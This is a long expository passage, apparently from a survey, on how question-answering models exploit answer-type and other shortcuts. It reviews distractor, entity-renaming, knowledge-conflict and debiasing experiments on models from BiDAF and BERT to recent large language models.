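Min and colleagues tried to replace the weak distractors. For each question, they collected 50 Wikipedia paragraphs with similar wording and used their single-paragraph model to pick the eight that seemed most likely to contain the answer. In a second version, they first removed paragraphs whose subject was a different type of entity from the subjects of the two necessary paragraphs. They also retrained the model on questions with the harder distractors. The table shows its F1 scores.

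| Distractors in the test | Trained with original distractors | Trained with harder distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08% | 59.12% |
| Harder | 46.84% | 60.10% |
| Harder and matched for type | 40.73% | 58.42% |

Before retraining, the harder distractors lowered the score by 20.2 points, and matching them for type lowered it by another 6.1. The first drop is difficult to interpret because the distractors were selected using the same model, so they targeted its mistakes. The second is closer to an effect of type, but the filter was crude. It could match one person with another without ensuring that any distractor described a second actress who had held a government position.

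Retraining brought the score on type-matched distractors back to 58.42%. Min and colleagues infer that the new distractors were still too weak. The retrained model still read one paragraph at a time, so it cannot have recovered by learning to combine paragraphs. Their view is also supported by the model's score of 53.12% when it had to search 500 paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, with the necessary ones added. A set that large would normally contain many entities of the same broad type, so the model must have had other ways to choose.

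The recovery can also mean that the original drop overstated the model's dependence on type. With the original distractors, the model could often find the answer by looking for the only animal or actress, so training did little to teach it finer distinctions. Harder training examples may have taught it to use more of the question. After this training, it lost only 1.7 points when the harder distractors were also matched for type, even though its training distractors had not been matched that way.

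These readings are compatible, since the first is about the benchmark and the second is about the model. The scores show that most of HotpotQA does not require two-step reasoning, even with harder distractors. But the retrained model was not necessarily still relying on answer type, since it may have read the right paragraph fairly well and skipped only the step that linked it to the other paragraph.

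The model may instead have learned to recognise the new distractors. This happened when Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on sentences like those in AddSent, which raised its AddSent score from 34.8% to 70.4%. They then replaced fake answers such as "Jeff Dean" with others such as "Charles Babbage" and moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph. On this version BiDAF scored 39.2%, barely better than the 34.3% it scored without the extra training. Min and colleagues' retrained model seems less dependent on particular distractors, because it scored about the same on all three sets of them. But on the original set it scored 8 points lower than the model trained on that set, either because it had stopped using cues that worked there or because the training and test passages no longer matched.

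### Plausible wrong answers in SQuAD 2.0

A benchmark can also make the existing candidates wrong by changing the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) does this in SQuAD 2.0, for which crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions whose answers were not in the paragraphs. Each question had to be about people or things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible answer of the right type. If a question asked which company began in 1992, for instance, the paragraph had to mention a company. Otherwise a system could tell that the question was unanswerable just by finding no candidates.

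One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the treaty's name, which the paragraph doesn't give, and marked the Bald Eagle Protection Act as the plausible answer. To reject that answer, a system has to distinguish the treaty from the act.

The best of the three systems that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tested was DocQA with ELMo, a pre-trained language model. It scored 85.8% F1 when trained and tested on the original SQuAD, and 66.3% when trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0. People scored 5.4 points higher than the system on the original and 23.2 points higher on SQuAD 2.0. A system that never answered would have scored 48.9% on SQuAD 2.0.

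An unanswerable question can be easy even when the paragraph contains a plausible answer. The same system reached 89.6% when the unanswerable questions came from Jia and Liang's rules for swapping names, numbers and antonyms. Those rules leave the old answer in the paragraph as a candidate of the right type. The system could probably spot many of these questions because the substituted words did not appear in the paragraph. It scored 67.6% on the development set with questions written by people, which had to mention things in the paragraph.

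When the three systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they gave exactly the plausible answer between 49% and 55% of the time. People made fewer such mistakes, but when they did, they gave the plausible answer 46% of the time. These rates show that the distractors were tempting, but because the rate for people was similar, they don't show that the systems chose by type.

Some of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are also poor. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples of 15 benchmarks for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* and found many that were ambiguous or made no sense. One is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Its writer apparently just changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing question. BERT may have learned from such wording to return no answer, which it did in the negation test.

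### Distractor tests on large language models

Jia and Liang's AddSent test is still in use, but mostly on small models. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh applied it to ELECTRA-small in 2026, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run it on a large language model. Recent distractor tests use multi-step questions instead.

In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) first tried AddDoc, an older test that gives HotpotQA examples extra paragraphs worded like the question. AddDoc had worked well against models trained on HotpotQA, but it did not lower the scores of the open language models Llama 2 and Mixtral. Llama 2 70B's F1 score rose slightly, from 53.9% to 54.6%.

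They then made distractors with a more complete false story. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The program changed "home" to "playoff", and GPT-4 wrote two paragraphs to fit. In the first, the team played its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and in the second, this arena holds 4,500 people. To reject 4,500, a model has to distinguish home games from playoff games. People in a small study had no difficulty with such passages.

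In the main test, half of the fake paragraphs offered a competing answer and the other half supplied the false first step. A variation used the same number of fake paragraphs, but all of them offered competing answers. If models chose mainly by type, the variation should have been harder. The table compares the losses in F1 with Longformer, an older kind of model that Bhuiya and colleagues trained on HotpotQA.

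| Model | F1 without fake paragraphs | Loss in the main test | Loss when every fake paragraph had a competing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 45.8% | 12.0 | 7.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 67.7% | 14.5 | 10.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.1% | 19.7 | 15.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2% | 24.4 | 16.1 |
| Longformer | 82.1% | 19.8 | 23.7 |

Only Longformer did worse with more competing answers. The language models were more vulnerable to a false chain of reasoning, which suggests that they followed the steps but overlooked a detail. This is a different failure of careful reading from picking any number that could be a seating capacity. GPT-4 also lost 14 points in the hardest version, which had four fake paragraphs.

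A smaller experiment comes closer to a minimal pair. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) gave Llama 2 7B two statements with invented names, one placing a species in a genus and the other placing that genus in a family, and asked for the species' family. Adding a second species, genus and family in identical wording halved the probability the model gave to the right answer, as would happen if it chose at random between the two families. Only the names connect each species to its family, so answer type and the surrounding words can't identify the right one. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and later models may well distinguish the two chains.

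Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) tested newer models with *CRiT-QA*, which adapts questions that take two to four steps. They replaced the names in the supporting paragraphs with invented ones so that models could not answer from memory. They also added false chains that branch off at each step, with wrong answers of the same type as the right ones. The false chains lowered exact match from 50.86% to 47.74% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 24.77% to 19.30% for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Gemini lost about 6% of its score and Qwen about 22%. Gemini's loss may be larger, because the paper's main results report its score as 44.27% on what appears to be the same test.

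Part of these losses could come from having more to read. No version added paragraphs without competing answers, and even harmless text can lower a score. In *Bactrainus* (2025), Llama 3.1 models scored lower when given the full text of the necessary HotpotQA paragraphs instead of only the relevant sentences. F1 fell by 2.08 points for the 8B model and 0.81 for the 70B model.

Larger models may not always resist distractors better. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) suggests that they generally do, based on how several models handled irrelevant search results. But *Bactrainus* found that Llama 3.1 70B kept a smaller fraction of its best score than the 8B model did when given all of HotpotQA's distractors.

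Developers have also begun to train models on this kind of passage. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) used a language model to write distractors that share names, relations or answer types with the right chain of reasoning but lead to a wrong conclusion. The researchers discarded any that contained the right answer or made the question ambiguous. This training may teach models to check candidates more carefully. But given BiDAF's results with AddSent, a good score on similar distractors would not be enough to show that, and a fair test would need distractors of a kind the model had not trained on.

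## Tests that replace names, and answers recalled from memory

A model can also get a name right without reading the passage because it already associates the name with the question. If its training text often mentioned Jane Austen alongside *Pride and Prejudice*, it can answer "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" from memory. Such recall depends on knowing the particular name, unlike type matching, which accepts any person's name for a "who" question.

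### Separating recall from type matching

Replacing the name separates the two. Suppose an experimenter changes "Jane Austen" to "Ilse Brandt" throughout a passage about the novel and counts "Ilse Brandt" as the correct answer. Some versions of the passage also mention Thomas Egerton, the novel's publisher.

| People in the passage | Recall alone | Type matching alone | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
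| Jane Austen | Austen (correct) | Austen (correct) | Austen (correct) |
| Ilse Brandt | Fails | Brandt (correct) | Brandt (correct) |
| Jane Austen, Thomas Egerton | Austen (correct) | Austen or Egerton | Austen (correct) |
| Ilse Brandt, Thomas Egerton | Fails | Brandt or Egerton | Brandt (correct) |

How recall fails depends on the system. A system that writes its own answers may still return "Jane Austen" even though the name is no longer in the passage. One that selects a span can only return text from the passage, so it has to choose an answer in some other way.

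Replacing a person's name with another does not make type matching less effective, provided the system recognises the new name as a person's. If a score does not fall after renaming, memory of the old names did not produce it, but type matching still could have. Testing for type matching requires a different change, such as adding another person's name to the passage.

A lower score after renaming is harder to interpret, because new names can make a task harder even when there is nothing to remember. *ALIAS* (2026) measured this effect for language models that write formal software specifications. On tasks the models had not trained on, renaming lowered the scores of two model families by 1.3 and 4.9 points.

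### Renaming answers in five datasets

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, built a program that renames answers in four steps:

1. A named-entity tagger finds answers that contain a person, an organisation, or a country, state or city.
2. The program labels the replaceable parts of each name, for example as a female first name, a surname or a city.
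3. It picks a random replacement with the same label.
4. It replaces every mention of the old name in the passage, the question and the reference answer.

The replacements were other answers from the same test set, names from public databases such as official US lists of personal names, or random strings such as "Uqlcs". Yan and colleagues tested BERT and two variants with different pretraining, RoBERTa and SpanBERT. The table shows BERT's exact-match score on the questions whose answers the program could rename.

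| Names in the test | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2% | 64.4% | 60.0% | 69.5% | 73.4% |
| From the same test set | 78.7% | 62.0% | 56.8% | 53.6% | 59.0% |
| From databases | 78.8% | 62.1% | 54.9% | 50.2% | 50.4% |
| Random strings | 76.9% | 59.0% | 49.5% | 23.6% | 25.4% |

Replacing names with others from a database lowered BERT's score by 2.4 points on the SQuAD questions whose answers the program could rename. Those questions make up only about a quarter of SQuAD, so the loss on the whole benchmark would be about 0.6 points. Memory of the answers' names therefore contributed very little to BERT's SQuAD score. But a model that chose every name by its type and the words nearby would also lose very little from the replacement.

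Other kinds of memory could still have helped the models, because the program renamed only the answer. In the *Pride and Prejudice* example, a model that knows Egerton was a publisher could reject him and choose the unfamiliar Ilse Brandt.

The losses were much larger on SearchQA and TriviaQA, at 19.3 and 23.0 points with database names. Both datasets rely on distant supervision, which pairs a question with text that contains the answer without checking that the text supports it. In the other three datasets, people marked the answers in the passages. Yan and colleagues suggest that models have trouble learning to read from distantly supervised examples and instead learn facts or habits tied to particular names. A model might choose "Jack Higgins" whenever a passage mentions him and the question asks for an author.

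The test passages have the same weakness. If a passage mentions Higgins but doesn't connect him with the book in the question, even a careful person could not find the answer after the name changes. Yan and colleagues did not test people on the renamed passages, so some of the drop in scores may come from questions that renaming made impossible. The original scores on those questions did not measure reading comprehension, because the answer had to come from outside the passage.

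### Unfamiliar names

Replacing the answers with other names from the TriviaQA test set lowered BERT's score by 14.4 points. Database names lowered it by a further 8.6 points, and random strings by another 25.0. The evidence in the passage stayed the same, so the additional losses must come mostly from how unfamiliar the names looked.

Unfamiliar names can also interfere with type matching. Yan and colleagues trained a tagger on SQuAD's passages and tested it on the answers. It recognised 84.4% of the original countries, states and cities and 83.4% of replacements from the same test set, but only 43.2% of replacements from the database. A model that doesn't recognise a name as a city will have trouble matching it to a question about a city. Names from the same test set therefore give a cleaner test of whether a model recalls answers from memory.

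This may be one reason why renaming places lowered scores the most. On TriviaQA, replacing names with ones from a database lowered BERT's score by 36.3 points for places, 19.0 for persons and 16.8 for organisations. Yan and colleagues point out that TriviaQA's training set has only about 12,000 place names, compared with 54,000 names of persons and 40,000 of organisations.

Pretraining also affected how accurate models were after names were replaced. BERT and RoBERTa learn by predicting individual hidden words or pieces of words, while SpanBERT predicts whole runs of hidden words, partly from the words at either end. RoBERTa and SpanBERT both lost 10.8 points on TriviaQA when the new names came from the same test set, which suggests that they relied on memory to a similar extent. But when the new names were random strings, SpanBERT scored 51.9% and RoBERTa 35.6%.

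Yan and colleagues then pretrained SpanBERT further to predict hidden entities. Its score with database names rose from 57.9% to 59.3% on SearchQA but fell from 84.9% to 84.3% on SQuAD. A larger model did not solve the problem, since the large version of BERT lost about as much on TriviaQA as the smaller one.

### African names in SQuAD 2.0

Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, replaced names throughout the passages, questions and answers of SQuAD 2.0 with African names from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Exact match fell by 3.9 points for DeBERTa-large, a newer relative of BERT, by 3.5 for RoBERTa-large and by 1.5 for BERT-large.

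To compare entity types, they left one type unchanged at a time and replaced the other five.

| Names left unchanged | BERT-large exact match |
|---|---|
| All (original test) | 80.83% |
| Organisations | 80.61% |
| Locations | 80.17% |
| Persons | 80.08% |
| Nationalities | 79.68% |
| Countries | 79.57% |
| None | 79.29% |
| Cities | 78.54% |

Siro and Ajayi single out person names as especially difficult, but keeping the original organisation names recovered more of the lost score than keeping the original person names. The differences are too small to rank the entity types firmly, and keeping the original city names lowered the score.

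The overall scores also understate the effect on questions that have an answer. BERT-large fell from 79.4% to 71.5% on those questions, but rose from 82.3% to 87.1% on questions without one, evidently because it predicted "no answer" more often when the names were unfamiliar.

Some of the new passages also conflict with real geography. In one example, "Normandy, to a region in France" became "Nairobi, to a region in Nigeria", although Nairobi is in Kenya. Models may do worse on such passages because the text contradicts what they learned in training.

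### Passages that contradict memory

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such contradictions deliberately. One of their questions asks whom the United States fought in the First World War. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage, and the model still answered "Germany".

They considered only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. If *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which it still gives the original answer after the change, and *p*ₛ is the share on which it gives the substitute, the memorisation ratio is:

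*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

The ratio counts only the cases where the model gave one of the two answers, and a ratio of 0 means that it never gave the original.

T5, a model that writes its answers, returned the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions and up to 75% after training on NewsQA. On questions from its training data, the ratio rose from below 15% for the smallest version (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

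An extractive version of RoBERTa almost never returned the original answer, which was no longer in the passage. But it chose something other than the substitute at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on NewsQA. In a sample of 40 such answers, about two-thirds were unrelated spans from the passage. Faulty substitutions may explain some of these errors, because people also found the expected answer less often in the altered passages (82%) than in the originals (91%).

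Another test used substitutes of the wrong type, such as the United Nations in place of Saint Peter as the guardian of the gates of heaven. When a name replaced a date or number in questions similar to the training data, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time. It gave the substitute more often when one kind of name replaced another. T5 seems to have used answer type as a sign of whether the passage was plausible, although a careful reader might also distrust a passage that gives a person's name as a date.

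Training on passages with substitute names of the right type reduced the memorisation ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) uses the same approach to create training data, with 76,953 replacement entities taken from SQuAD's passages. Such training teaches a model to take its answer from the passage, but not necessarily to read it, because the model could often find the substitute just by matching the answer type.

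Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, argue that passages contradicting known facts are a poor test of comprehension, since a model may understand a passage without accepting it as true. They recommend using made-up subjects, about which the model has no stored facts, so that "Bigos is a stew" becomes "Zorg is a stew". On 50 simple questions, GPT-3.5 scored below 70% F1 when the text contradicted known facts, as did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. All the models scored nearly 100% on the made-up versions.

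Each text was a single short statement, so a program could have answered many of the questions by matching words and types. Conditional sentences were more revealing, because the models often gave an answer for what Zorg is when the text only said what would happen "if Zorg were a stew". This mistake could not have come from memorized facts about Zorg, but word matching would produce it.

### Recent models

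Current language models usually follow a passage that contradicts the answer they would otherwise give. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models first answered without the sentence and then saw it, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. The sentence offered only one suitable answer, so these results show that the models followed the text but don't measure how carefully they processed it.

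In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent equivalent of the renaming test. They replaced the names, numbers and dates in 100 introductions from Wikipedia articles with invented ones of the same type. They used rules to keep the passages coherent, so that totals still added up and events stayed in order. All nine models did worse with the invented details on questions whose answers appear directly in the passage and were changed by the replacements. The losses ranged from 1.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 9.3 for OLMo 3 7B Think. They were statistically significant for six models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's loss of 3.1 points could be due to chance.

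At most 1% of the models' wrong answers to these questions repeated the real fact, so the models had not simply recalled the old answers. Changing numbers and dates could also lower scores. Tighidet and colleagues tested three models on questions whose answers stayed the same. Replacing only names clearly lowered one model's score, by 3.8 points, while replacing only numbers and dates clearly lowered another's, by 4.5 points. Familiar details seem to make a passage easier to use even when the model doesn't recall the answer.

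Renaming can also affect other reading tasks. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a multiple-choice test about insincere politeness, changing the characters' names lowered four models' scores by an average of 3.5 to 9.7 points, although the dialogue and plot stayed the same. The score of a fifth model, which the researchers had trained for the task, did not drop overall.

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, examined what models do when the text doesn't contain the answer. They wrote short texts about 995 public figures and asked three models to label each person's occupation, age group, country and gender using only the text. The models could also answer that the text did not include this information.

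Each public figure had up to four control names, which appeared in the same texts. One shared the figure's first name, one shared the surname, and one differed from the full name by a single edit. The fourth was an unrelated synthetic name matched for region and gender. If a model gave a memorized fact more often for the public figure than for the synthetic name, the difference had to come from information the model had stored about that person.

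When the text contradicted the facts, such as by describing a celebrity as a plumber in Winnipeg, none of the models gave a label from memory. Unfamiliar names don't explain this result, because the models had recognised 93% to 99% of the public figures in a separate test.

The result changed for one model when the text contained no relevant information, for example only that the person had joined a choir. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the occupation from memory for 17.0% of public figures, the age group for 14.9% and the country for 6.8%. It never did so for the synthetic names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered that the information was not in the text. Wang and Song left gender out of this comparison because a first name can suggest gender even when the model has no knowledge of the person.

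GPT-5.6 Luna filled in some labels without support from the text, and 98.6% of these were true of the public figure. A test that only compared its answers with the facts would have marked the true ones correct. Promising a bonus for specific answers raised the rate of unsupported occupation labels to 29.3%, and hiding the names reduced it to zero.

These were labelling tasks, so a model could supply a fact from memory that appeared nowhere in the text. An extractive system can use memory only to choose among the spans in the passage. The most similar extractive case is a passage that contains the right name but no evidence that it is the answer, as can happen in SearchQA and TriviaQA.

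## Training experiments on learning and unlearning the shortcut

Adding a distractor or replacing a name can show how a trained model behaves, but not how it learned to behave that way. Training experiments test this by changing the questions a model learns from. If models match types because it gives the right answer to many training questions, training on fewer such questions should make them do it less.

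### Three shortcuts on equal terms

*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* compares type matching, word matching and answer position, the shortcut of looking for the answer at the start of the passage. The researchers used a fixed rule for each shortcut to decide which questions it could solve.

| Shortcut | It can solve a question if |
|---|---|
| Answer position | The answer is in the first sentence of the passage |
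| Word matching | The answer is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question |
| Type matching | The answer is a named entity, and the passage contains no other entity of the same type |

The experiments include only questions whose answers are named entities. A counterexample to type matching is therefore a question whose passage contains at least one other entity of the same type as the answer.

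BERT and RoBERTa were trained only on questions that all three shortcuts (answer position, word matching and type matching) could solve, so the training data favoured none of them. The models were then tested on questions that only one shortcut, or none, could solve. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, they scored highest throughout training where only answer position worked. They scored lower where only word matching or only type matching worked, but still higher than where no shortcut did, so they had evidently learned a mixture of the three.

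When a model correctly answers a question with one candidate, it may therefore be relying on the answer's position as much as its type. But every shortcut always worked in the experiment's training data, while ordinary SQuAD training data includes many counterexamples to each, so the result doesn't measure how much a normally trained model relies on type.

To investigate why models preferred answer position, the researchers shifted the parameters of trained models in random directions. Training error tended to be lower and to rise more slowly around models that used answer position than around models that used the other two shortcuts. Training may settle on answer position more often because a wider range of parameter values gives low error.

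### The description length of each shortcut

The researchers measured how easy each shortcut is to learn by calculating a description length. This is the number of bits needed to send someone the correct answers to a set of questions when both sides already have the questions, the passages and a model that predicts the answers. A correct answer takes fewer bits to send when the model gives it a higher probability. If that probability is *p*, the answer takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit when *p* is 1/2 and 10 bits when *p* is 1/1,024.

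The model learns as the answers arrive:

1. The first 0.1% of the answers go out with no help from a model, as if every choice were equally likely.
2. A model trains on the answers sent so far and predicts the next portion.
3. This repeats with larger and larger portions until all the answers have gone out, and the total number of bits is the description length.

If a set of questions has a pattern that is easy to learn, the model needs only a few examples to start predicting well, and the total number of bits stays low. The table gives the totals, in thousands of bits, for sets of questions that only one shortcut could solve.

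| Shortcut that works | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

The SQuAD sets had 1,400 questions each and the Natural Questions sets had 4,000, so totals can't be compared between datasets. On SQuAD, the type-matching set took the most bits for both models. On Natural Questions, the type-matching set took about as many bits as the word-matching set and 1.6 to 1.9 times as many as the answer-position set.

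The differences on SQuAD are modest. BERT needed about 4.1 bits per answer on questions where only type matching worked and 3.3 on those where only answer position did. Choosing at random among the 5,050 spans of a 100-word passage would take 12.3 bits. These figures also reflect any other differences in difficulty between the sets of questions, so they don't measure the shortcuts alone.

### The same question with and without competitors

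Comparing different questions always leaves room for such differences. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, avoided most of them by making two versions of each question. They call type matching "question word matching" and built the pairs from SQuAD as follows:

1. They took questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where", and discarded any whose answer sentence contained another entity of the right type.
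2. They reworded each question by machine-translating it from English into German, then Chinese, then back into English. They kept it only if at most a quarter of its content words overlapped with the answer sentence, which made word matching difficult.
3. For the challenging version, they kept the whole passage. For the shortcut version, they deleted every other sentence that contained an entity of the right type.

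One question was reworded as "Who was named the most influential music girl?" The passage says that *Forbes* rated Beyoncé the most powerful female musician, and a later sentence says that she released an album with Lisa. In the challenging version, a model has to recognise the paraphrase to choose between the two women. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about Lisa, so Beyoncé is the only person a model can choose.

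This produced 6,306 pairs for training and 766 for testing. Lai and colleagues then varied how many of the training questions were shortcut versions. BiDAF's F1 on the challenging test questions fell from 69% when all the training questions were challenging to 55% when 90% were shortcut versions, while its score on the shortcut test questions changed little. BERT scored higher overall, but its score on challenging questions also fell as the share of shortcut versions rose.

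One test question asks when Martin Luther graduated. The passage says that he entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. After training on challenging questions alone, BiDAF tended to connect "graduate" with the degree and choose 1506. When more than 70% of the training questions were shortcut versions, it still associated "when" with a date but failed to find the right one.

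This might mean that the shortcut questions taught BiDAF to rely on the shortcut, or only that it saw too few challenging questions. When 90% of the training questions were shortcut versions, about 630 challenging ones remained. Training a model on those 630 alone would help separate these explanations. Either way, training on thousands of questions with a single candidate answer did little to teach BiDAF to choose between two.

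The shortcut was also quicker to learn. BERT took 250 training steps to reach 90% F1 on its training questions when they were shortcut versions, and 350 when they were challenging versions. In another test, Lai and colleagues masked units in BERT's last layer, so it had less information for choosing answers. It reached 91% F1 with 96 units on shortcut versions, but needed 384 on challenging ones.

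When BiDAF trained on a mixture with 90% shortcut versions, its score on shortcut questions rose quickly in the first 300 steps, then stayed at about 85%. Its score on challenging questions barely changed over the next 800 steps. Lai and colleagues suggest that training adjusts a model in whatever way reduces its errors fastest, which at first means learning the shortcut. Once the shortcut answers most of the questions, the few remaining errors have too little influence on training for the model to learn anything harder.

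When shortcut versions made up only 10% of the training data, the gap between the two test versions peaked at 27 points and then narrowed only to 24. Both versions have the same question and answer, so the gap must come from the deleted sentences rather than the wording of the question. Deleting them removed the competitors but also shortened the passage.

### Training with more counterexamples

Challenging examples alone may not remove the difference, since 24 points remain. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* tests this with ordinary SQuAD questions. The researchers trained BERT on sets of 5,000 questions, raising the share of counterexamples to each shortcut from 0% to 100%.

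For answer position, the gap closed when counterexamples made up 70% of the training set, with BERT scoring equally well whether or not the answer was in the first sentence. With more counterexamples, it got worse at questions with answers in the first sentence. For type matching, the gap never properly closed. At almost every proportion, BERT did better on passages with a single candidate, and it also did better on questions that word matching could solve. The researchers conclude that changing the mix of training questions is not enough to stop a model from learning type matching and word matching.

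But a gap can appear without a shortcut. A sentence is no harder to understand because it comes second in a passage, so answer position should not affect a careful reader's accuracy. Several candidates, however, give any reader more ways to go wrong. Suppose a reader understands 90% of passages and otherwise picks a suitable name at random, as a person might after forgetting a detail. That reader will get every question right when there is one candidate and 95% right when there are two.

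Rondeau and Hazen's candidate counts faced the same objection. To answer it, researchers need to know how people do on the same questions.

### A human baseline

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, used a measure that allows such a comparison. It comes from earlier experiments by an overlapping team, which called it prediction bias and applied it to people as well as models. For type matching, it works in four steps:

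1. A tagger counts the entities in each SQuAD passage that fit the question word, such as persons for "who".
2. A threshold on this count divides the questions into two groups. The researchers chose the threshold that produced the largest gap.
3. A program draws 800 questions at random from each group and scores the answers. It repeats this 100 times to get a range of likely scores for each group.
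4. The prediction bias is the distance between the two ranges, or zero if they overlap.

The team calculated the human baseline by scoring the extra answers people had given to SQuAD questions. The table shows the prediction bias and the exact match on the lower-scoring group, in points.

| Reader | Exact match on the harder group | Prediction bias |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 78.6% | 2.5 |
| ELECTRA-base | 82.7% | 2.7 |
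| RoBERTa-base | 83.0% | 3.2 |
| T5-large | 85.4% | 1.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.5% | 0.9 |
| T0 | 79.3% | 5.4 |
| Flan-T5-large | 86.8% | 0.0 |
| People | 82.5% | 0.7 |

The first five models were trained on SQuAD. The three smaller ones had a clearly larger bias than people, while RoBERTa-large had about the same bias as people. T0 and Flan-T5 are general-purpose models trained on many tasks, and they were tested without further training. Only Flan-T5's tasks included SQuAD, yet T0 had the largest bias in the table, so a model can evidently acquire this bias without training on SQuAD.

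Prediction bias also makes gaps look smaller than they are. If the ranges are ordinary 95% confidence intervals, a score of about 80% on 800 questions is uncertain by almost 3 points in each direction, so two groups have to differ by more than 5 points before the bias rises above zero. On that assumption, BERT-base scored roughly 8 points lower on the harder group, and people scored roughly 6 points lower. Only the difference of about 2 points between BERT's gap and people's is evidence of a shortcut.

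Even this comparison has weaknesses. People mostly disagree on SQuAD about where an answer begins and ends, so the human gap may have little to do with choosing the wrong name. A bigger problem is that BERT's threshold was zero, which seems to separate passages with no suitable entity from those with at least one, rather than those with one candidate from those with several. The measure may therefore be a poor test of how much competing names matter.

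Štefánik and colleagues describe the same shortcut differently, as choosing the first entity in the passage that fits the question word. They report the bias as a percentage of each model's score, which ranged from 1.07% to 3.70% for ten models trained on SQuAD, with BERT-base the highest. All ten relied more on question words appearing near the answer than on this shortcut, and their scores fell by 4.13% to 11.57% when those words were farther away. This fits the AddSent results, in which wording seemed to mislead models at least as much as answer type.

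Small differences between models mean little here. Two versions of RoBERTa-base, trained on SQuAD by different teams, lost 1.07% and 2.64%. That difference is more than half the range across all ten models.

### How debiasing works

A debiasing method changes how much a model learns from each training question, rather than changing the mix of questions. It first trains a bias model that receives only the information a shortcut would use. The main model then learns less from the questions the bias model answers correctly.

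Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, used four bias models. One received the passage and only the question word, such as "when". Another received no question, a third was trained only on the sentence most similar to the question, and the fourth was a small, simplified BiDAF. The results for the question-word model show how many questions a model can answer using only the passage and the expected answer type.

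| Dataset | Solved with the question word | Solved with no question | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 17.9% | 8.8% | 9.1 |
| HotpotQA | 26.8% | 18.2% | 8.6 |
| TriviaQA | 29.6% | 26.8% | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 16.2% | 7.9% | 8.3 |
| Natural Questions | 47.5% | 38.5% | 9.0 |

The 17.9% on SQuAD is well above the 7.0% exact match that BiDAF reached from one word of the question when it hadn't been trained on such short questions. Natural Questions looks far more open to the shortcut than SQuAD mainly because a model can find more of its answers with no question at all. Those answers may be the most prominent names in the passage. The question word adds 8 to 9 points on every dataset except TriviaQA, where many questions don't begin with one.

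For each bias model, a training question receives a weight:

*w* = *p* × (1 − *E*_bias / *E*_full)

Here *p* is the probability that the bias model gave to the correct answer, or zero if it chose another answer. *E*_bias and *E*_full are the exact-match scores of the bias model and of a model trained normally on the same dataset. The second factor reduces the weight when a shortcut solves much of the dataset, because ignoring those questions would leave too little to learn from. Wu and colleagues then use the smallest of the four weights, so a question counts as biased only if all four bias models answer it correctly.

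The main model learns to match the probabilities of the normally trained model, a technique called knowledge distillation. One version of the method first brings those probabilities closer together by raising each to the power 1 − *w*, where *w* is the weight, and rescaling them to add up to 1. With a weight of 0.5, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. The main model still learns which answer is more likely, but learns to give it a lower probability.

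With BERT trained on Natural Questions, this version raised exact match on that dataset from 63.66% to 64.95%, and raised the average on six datasets not used in training from 33.99% to 36.35%. Debiasing with only the question-word model, which acts on answer type alone, gave about 61.1% on Natural Questions, 2.6 points below the same baseline, and about 35.6% on the other six, 1.6 points above it.

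Higher scores on other datasets don't prove that a model has unlearned a shortcut. When Wu and colleagues kept the debiasing weights but removed the distillation, the gain on the six other datasets disappeared. Debiasing also helped least on RelationExtraction, where a model gains little from giving up the shortcut because it still works. The question-word model solved 30.16% of questions there, compared with less than 13% on each of the other five datasets.

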